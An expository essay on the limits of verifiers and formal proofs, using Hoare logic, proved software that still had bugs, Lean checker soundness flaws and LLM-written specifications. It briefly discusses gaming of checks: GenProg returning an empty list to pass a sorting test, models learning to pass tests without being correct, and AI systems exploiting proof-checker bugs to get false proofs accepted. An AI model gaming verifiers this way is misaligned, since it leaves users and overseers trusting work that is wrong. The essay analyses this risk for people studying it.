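# Why a verifier certifies only the properties its specification names

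## What does a verifier check, and what follows from a pass?

A verifier is a procedure that compares an artifact with a specification and then accepts, rejects or scores the artifact. The artifact might be a program, a mathematical proof, a circuit, a drug molecule or a trained AI model. The specification states explicitly what the artifact must satisfy, and it may be a logical formula, a list of test cases or a function that computes a number. The generator is whatever proposes the artifacts. For most of the history of engineering it was a person, but increasingly it is a search program or a language model that produces candidates faster than anyone can read them. People's trust in the result then depends mostly on the verifier.

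Generator and verifier often work in a loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one such loop in AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, and a language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones. An evaluator, which is deterministic code normally written by the user, runs and scores each new program, and the high scorers are used to produce the next round. The language model may propose anything, but only the evaluator's score determines which programs survive. On 67 mathematical problems, the loop mostly rediscovered the best known solutions, and it improved on several of them.

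### Tests, proofs and scores

A test suite runs a program on a chosen list of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it checks the program only on those inputs. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues quantify this limit in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. If a program goes wrong on a fraction ε of its inputs and a tester draws k inputs at random, the chance that every test passes is (1 − ε)^k. If the bug affects one input in ten thousand, a thousand tests miss it about 90% of the time, and the tester would need roughly 30,000 to bring that chance down to 5%. Real testers aim at known trouble spots instead of drawing at random, which helps a good deal with the kinds of bug that somebody has already thought of. Other bugs appear only in circumstances that an ordinary test run never creates, such as two processes touching the same data at once, or a power cut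 between two writes to disk.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes testing, which checks a specification against finitely many inputs, from proof, which checks it against all possible inputs. In practice, the generator supplies the program with a derivation showing that it meets its specification, and a fixed piece of software called a proof checker (Lean is widely used) checks each step. The proof covers every input only within a mathematical model of the programming language and the machine, so it can be correct while the real program fails on a compiler or chip that departs from the model.

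A score ranks artifacts but does not separate good ones from bad ones. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) defines the target of a score-driven search as the program p with the largest value V(p), and the target of a proof search as a certificate π for which the verifier returns 1. Finding the best program so far does not show whether a better one exists. The meaning of a score also depends on how it was built. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an AlphaEvolve experiment in algebraic geometry, ties the meaning of its own high-scoring functions to the finite set of test cases, the available features, the penalties and the stopping rule.

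Small choices in the arithmetic can change what a score guarantees. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, gives the example of a game-playing program whose score is the number of matches won plus w times the fraction of possible points scored. The guide recommends setting w below 1. Because the fraction never exceeds 1, an extra win then outweighs any difference in points, and the whole-number part of the score is the number of wins. If w were 5, a score of 12 could come from eleven wins or from eight, and would guarantee only seven. The same problem arises when a score includes requirements that are supposed to be absolute. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises users to express even hard constraints as penalties, because a near miss gives a search more information than a flat failure. That is sensible for the search, but a high total then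 no longer shows that the artifact meets every constraint, unless the penalties are large enough to rule out a high score for any artifact that violates one.

People can apply a stronger check after a weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues report an example from the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve used scores to find a promising general construction. Two other AI systems then helped verify it: Deep Think derived a proof that the construction works, and AlphaProof turned that proof into a form that Lean could check.

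### The Hoare triple

The usual notation for a program's specification comes from Hoare's 1969 paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces its ideas back through Robert Floyd in 1967 to Alan Turing in 1949. Hoare wrote P{Q}R, which present-day texts write as {P} C {Q}. C is a program, P (the precondition) is a statement about the program's variables before it runs, and Q (the postcondition) is a statement about them afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, Q will be true when C finishes.

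Hoare supplied rules for deriving such triples from a program's text. For an assignment that sets x to the value of an expression, whatever should hold of x afterwards must hold of the expression beforehand. For two steps in sequence, the postcondition of the first must serve as the precondition of the second. For a loop, one looks for a statement that each pass through the loop preserves, now called a loop invariant. If it is true at the start, it is still true when the loop stops, and by then the loop's condition is false.

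His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y;  q := 1 + q)
```

When the program divides x = 17 by y = 5, the remainder r goes 17, 12, 7, 2 while the quotient q goes 0, 1, 2, 3. The loop invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start because r equals x and q is zero, and each pass through the loop preserves it by subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q. The loop stops when r is less than y. So the program satisfies the triple with precondition "true" and postcondition "r < y and x = r + y × q", which Hoare derives in twelve lines.

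Hoare's variables range over the non-negative integers, so the divisor y can be 0, in which case the division program subtracts zero forever. The theorem still holds because a triple constrains only the runs that finish. A program that loops forever on all inputs therefore satisfies every triple. Hoare called the property proved a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness, and he listed the missing guarantee of termination among the deficiencies of his rules.

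Hoare's rules also assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects, such as changing another variable. In a language that permits side effects, the programmer must first prove their absence. Hoare's assertions concern the values of program variables, which do not include elapsed time or power consumption, so one must extend the notation to state a requirement about either.

### What a pass certifies

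Let S be the set of all artifacts that meet a given specification. A verifier is sound if it accepts only members of S. For any property, such as "finishes within a second", let T be the set of all artifacts that have it. A pass from a sound verifier certifies the property exactly when S is a subset of T, meaning that every artifact that meets the specification has the property.

An accepted artifact belongs to S, so if S lies inside T, the artifact also belongs to T. But if S contains even one artifact that lacks the property, someone who knows only the specification, that the verifier is sound, and that an artifact passed cannot rule out that the accepted artifact lacks it.

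A property can therefore follow from a pass even if the specification never mentions it. A proof that a program returns the square of a whole number also certifies that the program never returns a negative number. Hoare built this into his logic as the rule of consequence, under which a program that guarantees a result also guarantees everything that result implies. So in the claim that a verifier certifies only the properties its specification names, "names" has to mean "states or implies". A property is unnamed if the specification neither states nor implies it, which means that some member of S lacks it.

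A pass shows that an artifact meets the specification only if the verifier is sound. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, describes candidate programs that return an unexpected type of value, which causes the evaluation function to award a high score by mistake. These programs don't meet the specification, so the checker is faulty and its owner can repair it. When an unwanted artifact does meet the specification, the checker has worked correctly and the specification needs to be repaired. A sound verifier can also be stricter than its specification, in which case a pass may certify more than the specification names. For example, a checker that accepts only programs without loops or recursion certifies that they finish, even if the specification doesn't require it. We may as well count such a restriction as part of the specification.

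The gap between S and what people want is also why specifications are useful. One advantage Hoare claimed for his method is that a programmer can always replace one subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. People who use the subroutine don't need to know how it works. But a proof that a program belongs to S doesn't distinguish it from other members of S, even when they differ in ways that somebody turns out to care about.

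### A sorting routine

Even for sorting a list of numbers, the obvious specification, that the output be in order, has failed in practice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving patches until the program passes its tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no two elements out of order.

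Someone patching the specification by hand might go through several versions before reaching a good one:

| What the specification requires of the output | An unwanted routine that meets it |
|---|---|
| It is in order | Return an empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | Return a list of zeros of that length |
| It is in order and has the same values as the input | Drop repeats, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3 |
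| It is in order and is a permutation of the input | Sort correctly, after trying every possible arrangement |

A permutation of the input contains each value exactly as many times as the input does. For a list of plain numbers, the last version of the specification allows only one output, since only one arrangement of those numbers is in order. Any two routines that meet it and finish therefore give the same output for every input. Here the specification fully captures functional correctness, the property of giving the right output for every permitted input.

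The routine in the last row is still useless. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, and a machine that tried a billion of them each second could need 77 years. Another routine might sort quickly but use all the computer's memory, or copy the data to a file that someone else can read. All of these routines are members of S. If the list holds customer records and the routine sorts them by surname, the specification again allows more than one output, because two customers called Smith may come out in either order.

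Other specifications have the same gap as the one in the first row. Lahiri gives an example for a routine that finds the common elements of two arrays. It requires that everything in the result occur in both arrays and that the result contain no repeats, so the empty list satisfies it. Lahiri corrects this by requiring that an element be in the result *if and only if* it occurs in both arrays. Sometimes the author leaves the gap on purpose. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote a specification for a function that identifies derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. It requires that whatever the function accepts is a derangement, so a function that accepts nothing would meet it. This was enough for them because they wanted only to distinguish one buggy version of the code from its fix, but a pass doesn't show that the function accepts every derangement.

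### Certificates and evidence

Suppose the sorting routine has passed a sound check against the permutation specification, and its buyer wants to know whether it copies data to a file. The pass doesn't certify anything about file copying, though it may still be evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on where the routine came from.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an artifact has a property the specification doesn't name equal, after a pass, the odds before it multiplied by the chance that an artifact with the property passes and divided by the chance that one without it passes. Both chances are measured among the artifacts that this particular generator produces. If the first chance is higher than the second, the pass makes the property more likely. If it is lower, the pass makes the property less likely, and strong selection for a score can make the property rarer among the selected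 artifacts than it was among the candidates.

A sorting routine written for a student's homework almost never copies data anywhere, and a pass hardly changes that estimate. A supplier who means to steal the data will make sure the routine sorts flawlessly, because a fault would bring people in to look at the code. A pass is therefore no reassurance when the supplier might be a thief, and if honest suppliers are a bit careless, it is slight evidence of theft. The specification and the verifier are the same in both cases, so what a pass suggests about theft depends on who wrote the routine. The certificate that the routine sorts correctly holds regardless of who wrote it or why.

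Looking back after forty years, Hoare (2009) admitted in *Retrospective* that he had underrated tests, and explained that they succeed because "they test the programmer, not the program." Rigorous testing drives careless programmers out of the profession, and the judgement of those who remain also shows in the parts of the program that no test reaches. Passing tests is therefore good evidence about the untested parts when the programmer is a person whose career depends on careful work, but weaker evidence when a language model trained to pass tests wrote the program. Every correct program passes a test suite, but so do many incorrect ones, and Amrollahi and colleagues warn that a model may learn to produce programs that pass without necessarily being correct. They present this as a structural risk, by analogy with overfitting, and do not claim to have measured it.

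A thousand passing tests certify that the program gives the expected output on those thousand inputs. They don't check its correctness on other inputs, so they give only evidence of it, which may be strong or weak. Similarly, a proof certifies that the program meets its written specification, but gives only evidence that the program does what its user wanted. Hoare later came to think that setting proof against testing had been his basic mistake, because both are ways of accumulating evidence. He still held that verification works only against errors that somebody has specified accurately.

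### Rice's theorem

We can add the missing requirements to the specification, such as that the routine always finishes and never writes to a file, but naming a property doesn't guarantee that anyone can check it. In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem, which covers properties of what a program does rather than how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

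No tool can tell, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Suppose one could, and we wanted to know whether an unrelated program A stops on some input. We could write a new program that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then sorts its list in the normal way. The new program sorts correctly if A stops, and never starts sorting if A runs forever. The tool's answer for the new program would therefore show whether A stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine that for all programs. The same argument rules out a tool that checks whether any given program never writes to a file. Here the new program runs A inside a simulation, so that A's own writes don't reach real files, and then writes to a file itself.

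The theorem rules out a tool that decides every case, but there are two common ways to work within that limit. The first is to reject programs based on their text. If a language has a single instruction for writing files, a checker can refuse every program that contains it. No program that writes to a file gets through, but the checker also refuses some harmless programs whose write instruction would never have run. The second is to require the generator to supply a proof. The checker then only has to confirm that one proof is valid for one program, rather than decide a general question. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that some correct programs will have no proof in the chosen logic, or none that anyone finds with the time and money available.

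The second problem is large at present, at least on the researchers' figures. They took 189 small programming tasks from the Verina benchmark, each with a formal specification in Lean, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program for each. The model then had up to 50 attempts to prove its program correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove it incorrect. It proved 29 programs correct. Another 113 passed their tests but were proved neither correct nor incorrect. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 35 and 101. The researchers concede that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. Newer models would presumably prove more of them, but these were single small functions, and multi-file or concurrent software is harder to reason about.

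## Can a proof be right and the program still fail?

The trusted base of a program proof is everything the proof assumes without checking, such as the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much a proof is worth when it rests on such assumptions.

### The dispute over program proofs

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs would never do for software what they do for mathematics. On their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, teach it and build on it. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, recalls their remark that only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of theorems published each year convince any sizeable group. Program proofs are long and tedious, so hardly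 anyone would read them. The three also argued that real specifications are too complex, and real programs change too often, for formal proof to be easy to justify.

The paper pleased some practitioners. Pomerantz, a manager at a Philadelphia company, wrote to the journal that it had explained to him why he should not seek formal proofs of his programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, wrote a critical letter to the editor. He later said the paper made excellent observations, but complained that it compared sensible engineering without proofs to a version of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts defended.

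At a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) asked in *The Limits of Correctness* whether a proof of correctness would have prevented a false alarm in 1960, when the American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack. Ladkin (1996) also discusses the incident in *Limiting Program Verification*. A proof compares a program with its specification, which is itself a simplified model of the world, but the proof doesn't check that model against the world. If the designers had forgotten the moon when they wrote the specification, a system proved correct would have raised the same alarm.

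In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished a program as an abstract text from a program as something that makes a physical machine act. A proof can establish with certainty what an abstract machine would do with the text, but any claim about what a real computer will do is an empirical prediction, because it depends on premises about the compiler and the chip that cannot be established by deduction. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability.

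Ten verification researchers replied in a joint letter that called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They accused him of misrepresenting their field's aims, since they had never promised certainty about physical machines. John Dobson and Brian Randell, in their 1989 response "Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality", took Fetzer's point to be familiar among specialists but thought the field's public claims had encouraged the belief he attacked. Hoare's 1969 paper has support for both sides. He claimed that pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all its properties, but he also wrote that even with a proved compiler and proved hardware, confidence would be limited by the reliability of the electronics.

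Fetzer was right about the logic, and his critics could accept that without giving up their work. The more useful question is the empirical one of where and how often proved programs fail. In 1988, too few programs of any significant size had been proved to answer it.

### A proved compression library

Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. They proved their version, called lean-zip, correct, and Lean's developers have presented the project as a demonstration of what AI can do with formal proof. In April 2026 a researcher tried to break lean-zip and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me.

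One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result returns the original. A later version lets the caller set the size limit. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so on its own it guarantees nothing about a file that an attacker built by hand. A compressor and decompressor that only copied their input would also satisfy it, although the project's other proofs cover the compression format itself.

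The researcher removed the theorems and documentation from the code so that the AI agent testing it would not give up early on learning that the code had been proved correct. The agent, a Claude model, then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to detect crashes. After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two other faults.

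One bug was in the archive parser, the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP files. Nobody had proved anything about this part. A ZIP file's header records how large the compressed data is, and the parser requested that much data without comparing it with the actual file size. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of compressed data made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` tool checks the header first.

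The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records to the size requested. On a 64-bit machine, a sum above 2^64 − 1 wraps around, starting again from zero, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes became a request for 23. The program would then read its data into a space far too small and overwrite the memory beyond it. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 then available, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

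Both faults are consistent with the theorem, because the proofs did not cover the parser and assumed that the runtime worked. But the clean result for the rest of the code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. The fuzzers tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, and the agent attributed the absence of these to Lean's type system, which protects Lean code whether or not anyone has proved theorems about it.

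### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for faults of this kind in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers and make them agree. Each came with a machine-checked proof. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, tested it on deliberately unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

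| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication code | 5 | The server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Disk code | 3 | The server erased its old backup before the new one was safely written |
| Resource limits | 3 | A packet was too large for the buffer that received it |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reported success although the prover had crashed |
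| Specification | 2 | A client's check could never fail |

The first three rows describe what the researchers call the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its eleven bugs made servers crash or hang. The researchers searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none.

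Many of the shim bugs occur because the real environment differs from the proof's model of it. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, a protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. When a packet arrived twice, the server applied an old update again and could overwrite newer data. Verdi also crashed in a function that its tools had generated from proved code. The function called itself once for every log entry that a lagging server had missed, and when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory reserved for them. The proof did not cover how much of that memory the function would use.

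The bugs in the verification tools are more worrying for anyone who relies on a pass. IronFleet's build program ran the verifier on each file and read its output. If the prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual error count, which could be zero, and then a separate message about the crash. The build program stopped reading after the count, so a crash could lead it to approve any program, even one that asserted an obvious falsehood. This happened in practice because IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, and the prover could not start. The developers accepted a patch that made the build program look for the crash message first.

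### WPA2 and the property nobody proved

In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof about the four-way handshake, the central exchange in the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2. They proved that the session key stays secret and that the device and the access point can each be sure of the other's identity. In 2017, when WPA2 protected most Wi-Fi networks, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack on it and pointed out that the attack violated neither property.

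In the handshake, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. After receiving the third, the device sends the fourth as an acknowledgement, installs the key and starts its packet counter from its initial value. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third again, so an attacker can force a resend by blocking the fourth. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets its counter. WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bytes computed from the key and the counter, so repeating a counter value with the same key produces the same stream. An attacker who knows the contents of one packet can then work out the contents of another encrypted with that stream.

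Jakob Jonsson had proved in 2002 that the encryption method was secure provided no counter value ever repeats under the same key. The handshake proof did not cover when a device should install the key. Both proofs were valid, but neither showed that the handshake prevents counter values from repeating under the same key. Devices that followed the Wi-Fi standard were exposed. Windows and iOS avoided this form of the attack because they ignored a repeated third message, contrary to the standard.

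The fix was to install a key only once. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published an analysis that included key installation and packet counters. Their model could detect the attack, and they used it to prove that the patched protocol prevents it. The original proof was correct, but detecting the attack required a larger model.

### Proofs that nobody ran

The proofs in the cases so far were sound, but the dispute over libcrux is partly about proofs that the build process never checked. Libcrux is a cryptographic library written in Rust and developed by Cryspen (called CE Labs in some documents in the dispute). In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, most of which he discovered himself.

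Nine of the bugs were in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another resembled the WPA2 attack, because a counter in hpke-rs could overflow and return to zero, making the library use the same number to encrypt different messages.

The other four faults were in specifications and proofs. One was in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step divides by a power of two and rounds to the nearest whole number, which requires first adding half the divisor. The specification instead added 1664, which is right for the neighbouring function, where the divisor is 3329. In the simplest case, it therefore required zero to decompress to 832 instead of zero. The Rust code used the right number. The second fault was also an error in the ML-KEM specification where the code was correct, the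 third was a false lemma, and the fourth was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures.

Checking a complete proof that the Rust code matched the ML-KEM specification would have exposed the disagreement between them at that rounding step. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, published by Kobeissi's company, explains why nobody noticed. The build system accepted proofs for a list of modules without checking them, and the module connecting the code to the specification was on that list. The false lemma, which claimed that a function returning numbers from 0 to 4095 returned only single-bit numbers, also went unchecked. The build system skipped its file by default because checking it was slow, although the project's documentation listed the file as fully verified.

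Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to Kobeissi's first disclosures before the faults in the proofs became public. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan wrote that verified libraries still contain bugs, usually in unverified components, and that users need to test those components. He admitted that he had introduced one of the bugs, in fallback code that his test machines never ran. He described libcrux as young, pre-release software whose documentation states which modules are proved, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

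The four later faults were in specifications and proofs, so they do not by themselves show that the verified code computed wrong answers. Bhargavan's reply has held up better on this point than in its claim that all the code had to be reverified before any change to the repository was merged. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no setting that ever turned the slow checks on. The false lemma's survival supports this finding, since a full check would have rejected it.

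Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Kobeissi's company sells security audits, and he says that Cryspen blocked his account and closed his proposed fixes. Cryspen later published security advisories for issues he had found. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post that openly takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that Cryspen "did not do great with these advisories". Kobeissi also compared libcrux with verified code from Amazon and found the same kinds of failure in both, but the projects differed in how well they documented what was proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

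### When the checker accepts a false proof

Even when someone does run a proof, the result depends on the checker. A small program called the kernel does Lean's final check, which limits how much code everyone must trust. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reported a flaw outside the kernel. A Lean function for extracting part of a text had a logical definition and a faster compiled version, and the two gave different answers for extremely large positions. A proof could use both answers to derive a contradiction, and from that prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

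This required a Lean option that accepts the result of running compiled code instead of having the kernel work through the calculation. The option adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean lists it among a theorem's assumptions when the user asks for them, so a careful reader could have seen that the proof depended on the compiler. The Lean team fixed the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch five days after it.

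Two months earlier, Lean's kernel itself had failed. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to the Lean project's account, quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel skipped a check on certain unused parameters in data type definitions, and the false proof exploited the omission. Lean's release notes (2026) record the fix on 28 July, the day the Lean team received the bug report. The August release corrected several other soundness bugs in the kernel.

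Independent checkers are the usual protection against such faults. Nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, did not have this bug, but a week-old version still accepted the false proof, which happened to exploit an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had only just fixed. Another checker, Lean4Lean, had copied the official kernel's handling of these data types, so it had the same bug. A second checker helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) also proves parts of a checker correct in Lean, which has already exposed one soundness bug.

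Honest users were unlikely to run into the July bug, because Lean's normal interface rejects the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. The proof's author had to send the definition to the kernel directly. The risk therefore depends on who writes the proofs. A mathematician who wants a theorem to be true has little reason to bypass the interface, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might discover that bypassing it works. The false Collatz proof was AI-assisted, and Trail of Bits was using GPT-5.6 when it found its flaw.

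De Millo, Lipton and Perlis worried that nobody would read program proofs. If the checker is sound, nobody needs to, and the social process they described shifts to the checker. Lean's kernel, for example, has thousands of users, and other people reimplement it and try to break it.

### Do proofs reduce bugs where they apply?

Defenders of formal verification argue that the faults remaining in verified software are mostly outside the proved part. Bhargavan cites as evidence HACL*, an older cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, which has 245,000 lines of verified source and about 1,800 lines of supporting C code. He reports that in nine years his team twice found mistakes in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the supporting code.

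Some of this clustering follows by definition. If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, the proved property cannot fail, so people will always trace a failure to an assumption, the specification or the checker. Fonseca and colleagues counted Verdi's memory crash as a shim bug even though it occurred in code generated from a proof. To test the defence, we need to know whether software with proofs has fewer faults in total, or fewer in the parts where faults are hardest to avoid.

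The study of distributed systems offers some support. It sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. It attributes the difference to redundancy, since a verified component can lack a property it was proved to have only if the code contains a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier hides it. The study does not compare the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users, and the methods of finding bugs differed. Jones (2017) objected on a mailing list that the fair comparison is with other methods of improving software at the same cost. Neither the study nor the zlib experiment made that comparison.

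Compilers provide a better test, because researchers could apply the same method to all of them. A team led by Xuejun Yang fed randomly generated programs to 11 compilers, one of which, CompCert, had a proof. They reported more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. The zlib experimenter notes that Yang's team found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes, which rewrite a program to run faster and are easy to get wrong.

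The libcrux faults are weak evidence either way. Where the Rust code was right and its specification wrong, the programmers had written correct code without the help of a checked proof.

Proofs also reduce the amount of code that people have to inspect. In Fonseca's study, the interface code that caused the bugs was typically only a few hundred lines long, and the researchers' testing kit for that code detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Attackers can use the same information to decide where to look, so the advantage goes to whoever tests the interface first. A proof can also cover part of the interface. Verdi crashed when a message exceeded the network's maximum packet size, whereas IronFleet's developers had proved that their messages always fit.

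## Who checks that the specification says what was meant?

A proof checker could have found that libcrux's code and specification disagreed about rounding, but not that the error was in the specification. Somebody had to compare the formula with the ML-KEM standard to learn that. A proof checker's inputs are a formal statement and a proof, so it can't check whether the statement matches what people meant.

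Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, describe the missing step as comparing two sets, the input-output pairs that the informal description allows and those that the formal specification allows. The specification is faithful if the sets are the same. If the formal set is too large, a wrong program can pass. If it is too small, a correct program may fail, which people tend to notice because they can't finish the proof. Nobody can write out the informal set in full, though, and Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness.

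### Vacuous, weak and unfaithful specifications

Suppose a function should take any integer x and return a larger integer y. A good specification has the precondition "true" and the postcondition y > x. A specification is vacuous if every program meets it, which can happen in two ways. If the postcondition is always true, such as y = y, any output will do. If no input satisfies the precondition, as with

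```
{x < x} C {y > x}
```

then the triple promises nothing about any run, and it holds even if C always returns zero. A proof checker will accept a proof of this triple, and it will be right to do so.

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, tried the second kind of vacuity on this same function. They kept the postcondition y > x and set the precondition to "false". The specification got a perfect score when judged on its postcondition alone, because the postcondition accepted all six correct pairs of input and output and rejected all six wrong ones. But the precondition admitted none of the three listed inputs that the function had to handle.

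A weak specification rules out some wrong programs but not all of them. Agarwal and colleagues give an example from a programming contest, where the task is to split a range of whole numbers into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. For each pair (a, b), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the condition

```
a % 2 != 0 || b % 2 != 0
```

which requires only that a and b are not both even. The numbers 3 to 6 can form pairs in three ways. The pairing (3, 4), (5, 6) is correct. The pairing (3, 5), (4, 6) is wrong, and the condition rejects it. The pairing (3, 6), (4, 5) is also wrong, because 3 divides both 3 and 6, but the condition accepts it. Leaving out what a program must not change is another common way to make a specification too weak.

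An unfaithful specification formalises a different problem, and it may do so with perfect precision. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. One reader would turn [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number. Another would drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. The two readings lead to different postconditions:

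```
x in result  ⇔  count(x, input) ≥ 1
x in result  ⇔  count(x, input) = 1
```

Each requirement is sensible, but no program meets both. A logician would find nothing wrong with either formula, because the error, if there is one, lies in the choice between them.

### Specifications written by language models

AI systems now write many programs and proofs, so it is natural to have them write the specifications too. The easiest way to score these specifications is to see whether they type-check, meaning that Lean or a similar tool accepts them as well-formed statements. Even the statement "true" type-checks, and Nair and colleagues argue that type-checking is a poor measure. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for 350 tasks from two Lean benchmarks, 189 from *VERINA* (2025) and 161 from *CLEVER* (2025), using four set-ups. Depending on the set-up, between 85% and 96% of the attempts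 on VERINA type-checked, and between 69% and 90% of those on CLEVER.

Type-checking also failed to protect the people who built the benchmarks. CLEVER's own reference specification for the area of a triangle with base a and height h is

```
a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → (2 * result) / a = h))
```

The first arrow should apply only to "result = 0", but it covers everything after it. The specification therefore requires nothing when the base is not zero. Nair and colleagues point out that it would allow a triangle with base 2 and height 3 to have area 999.

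Nair and colleagues print another CLEVER reference, for adding two integers, and treat it as equivalent to returning x + y. If they printed it accurately, it has a similar fault, because it uses an arrow ("implies") where an "and" belongs. It requires that some number r exist such that, *if* the function returns r, then r − x − y = 0. Choosing r = x + y satisfies this whatever the function returns, so every function meets the specification.

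Other studies use stricter measures. CLEVER requires a proof that the model's specification is logically equivalent to a hidden reference, and then a program proved to meet that reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated CLEVER's evaluation with newer models. VERINA first uses an AI prover to compare the specification with a reference, but this is rarely conclusive, so it mostly relies on tests. Verus-SpecGym uses programming contest problems and Verus, a verifier for Rust. It turns each specification into executable code, then checks whether it accepts and rejects the right examples. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the proof assistant Rocq and required a separate proof for each example.

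| Study | Tasks | What counts as success | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, first evaluation | 161 | Equivalence to the reference and a proved program | 1 task |
| Sosso and colleagues, on CLEVER | 161 | The same | Up to 59 tasks, among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 |
| Nair and colleagues, on VERINA | 189 | Accepts every correct example and rejects every wrong one | GPT-5.6 Sol: 95, 61, 29 and 0 tasks in the four set-ups |
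| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 | The same, for both inputs and outputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.8%, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%, Kimi K2.6 25.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 24.3%, GLM-5.1 21.5% |
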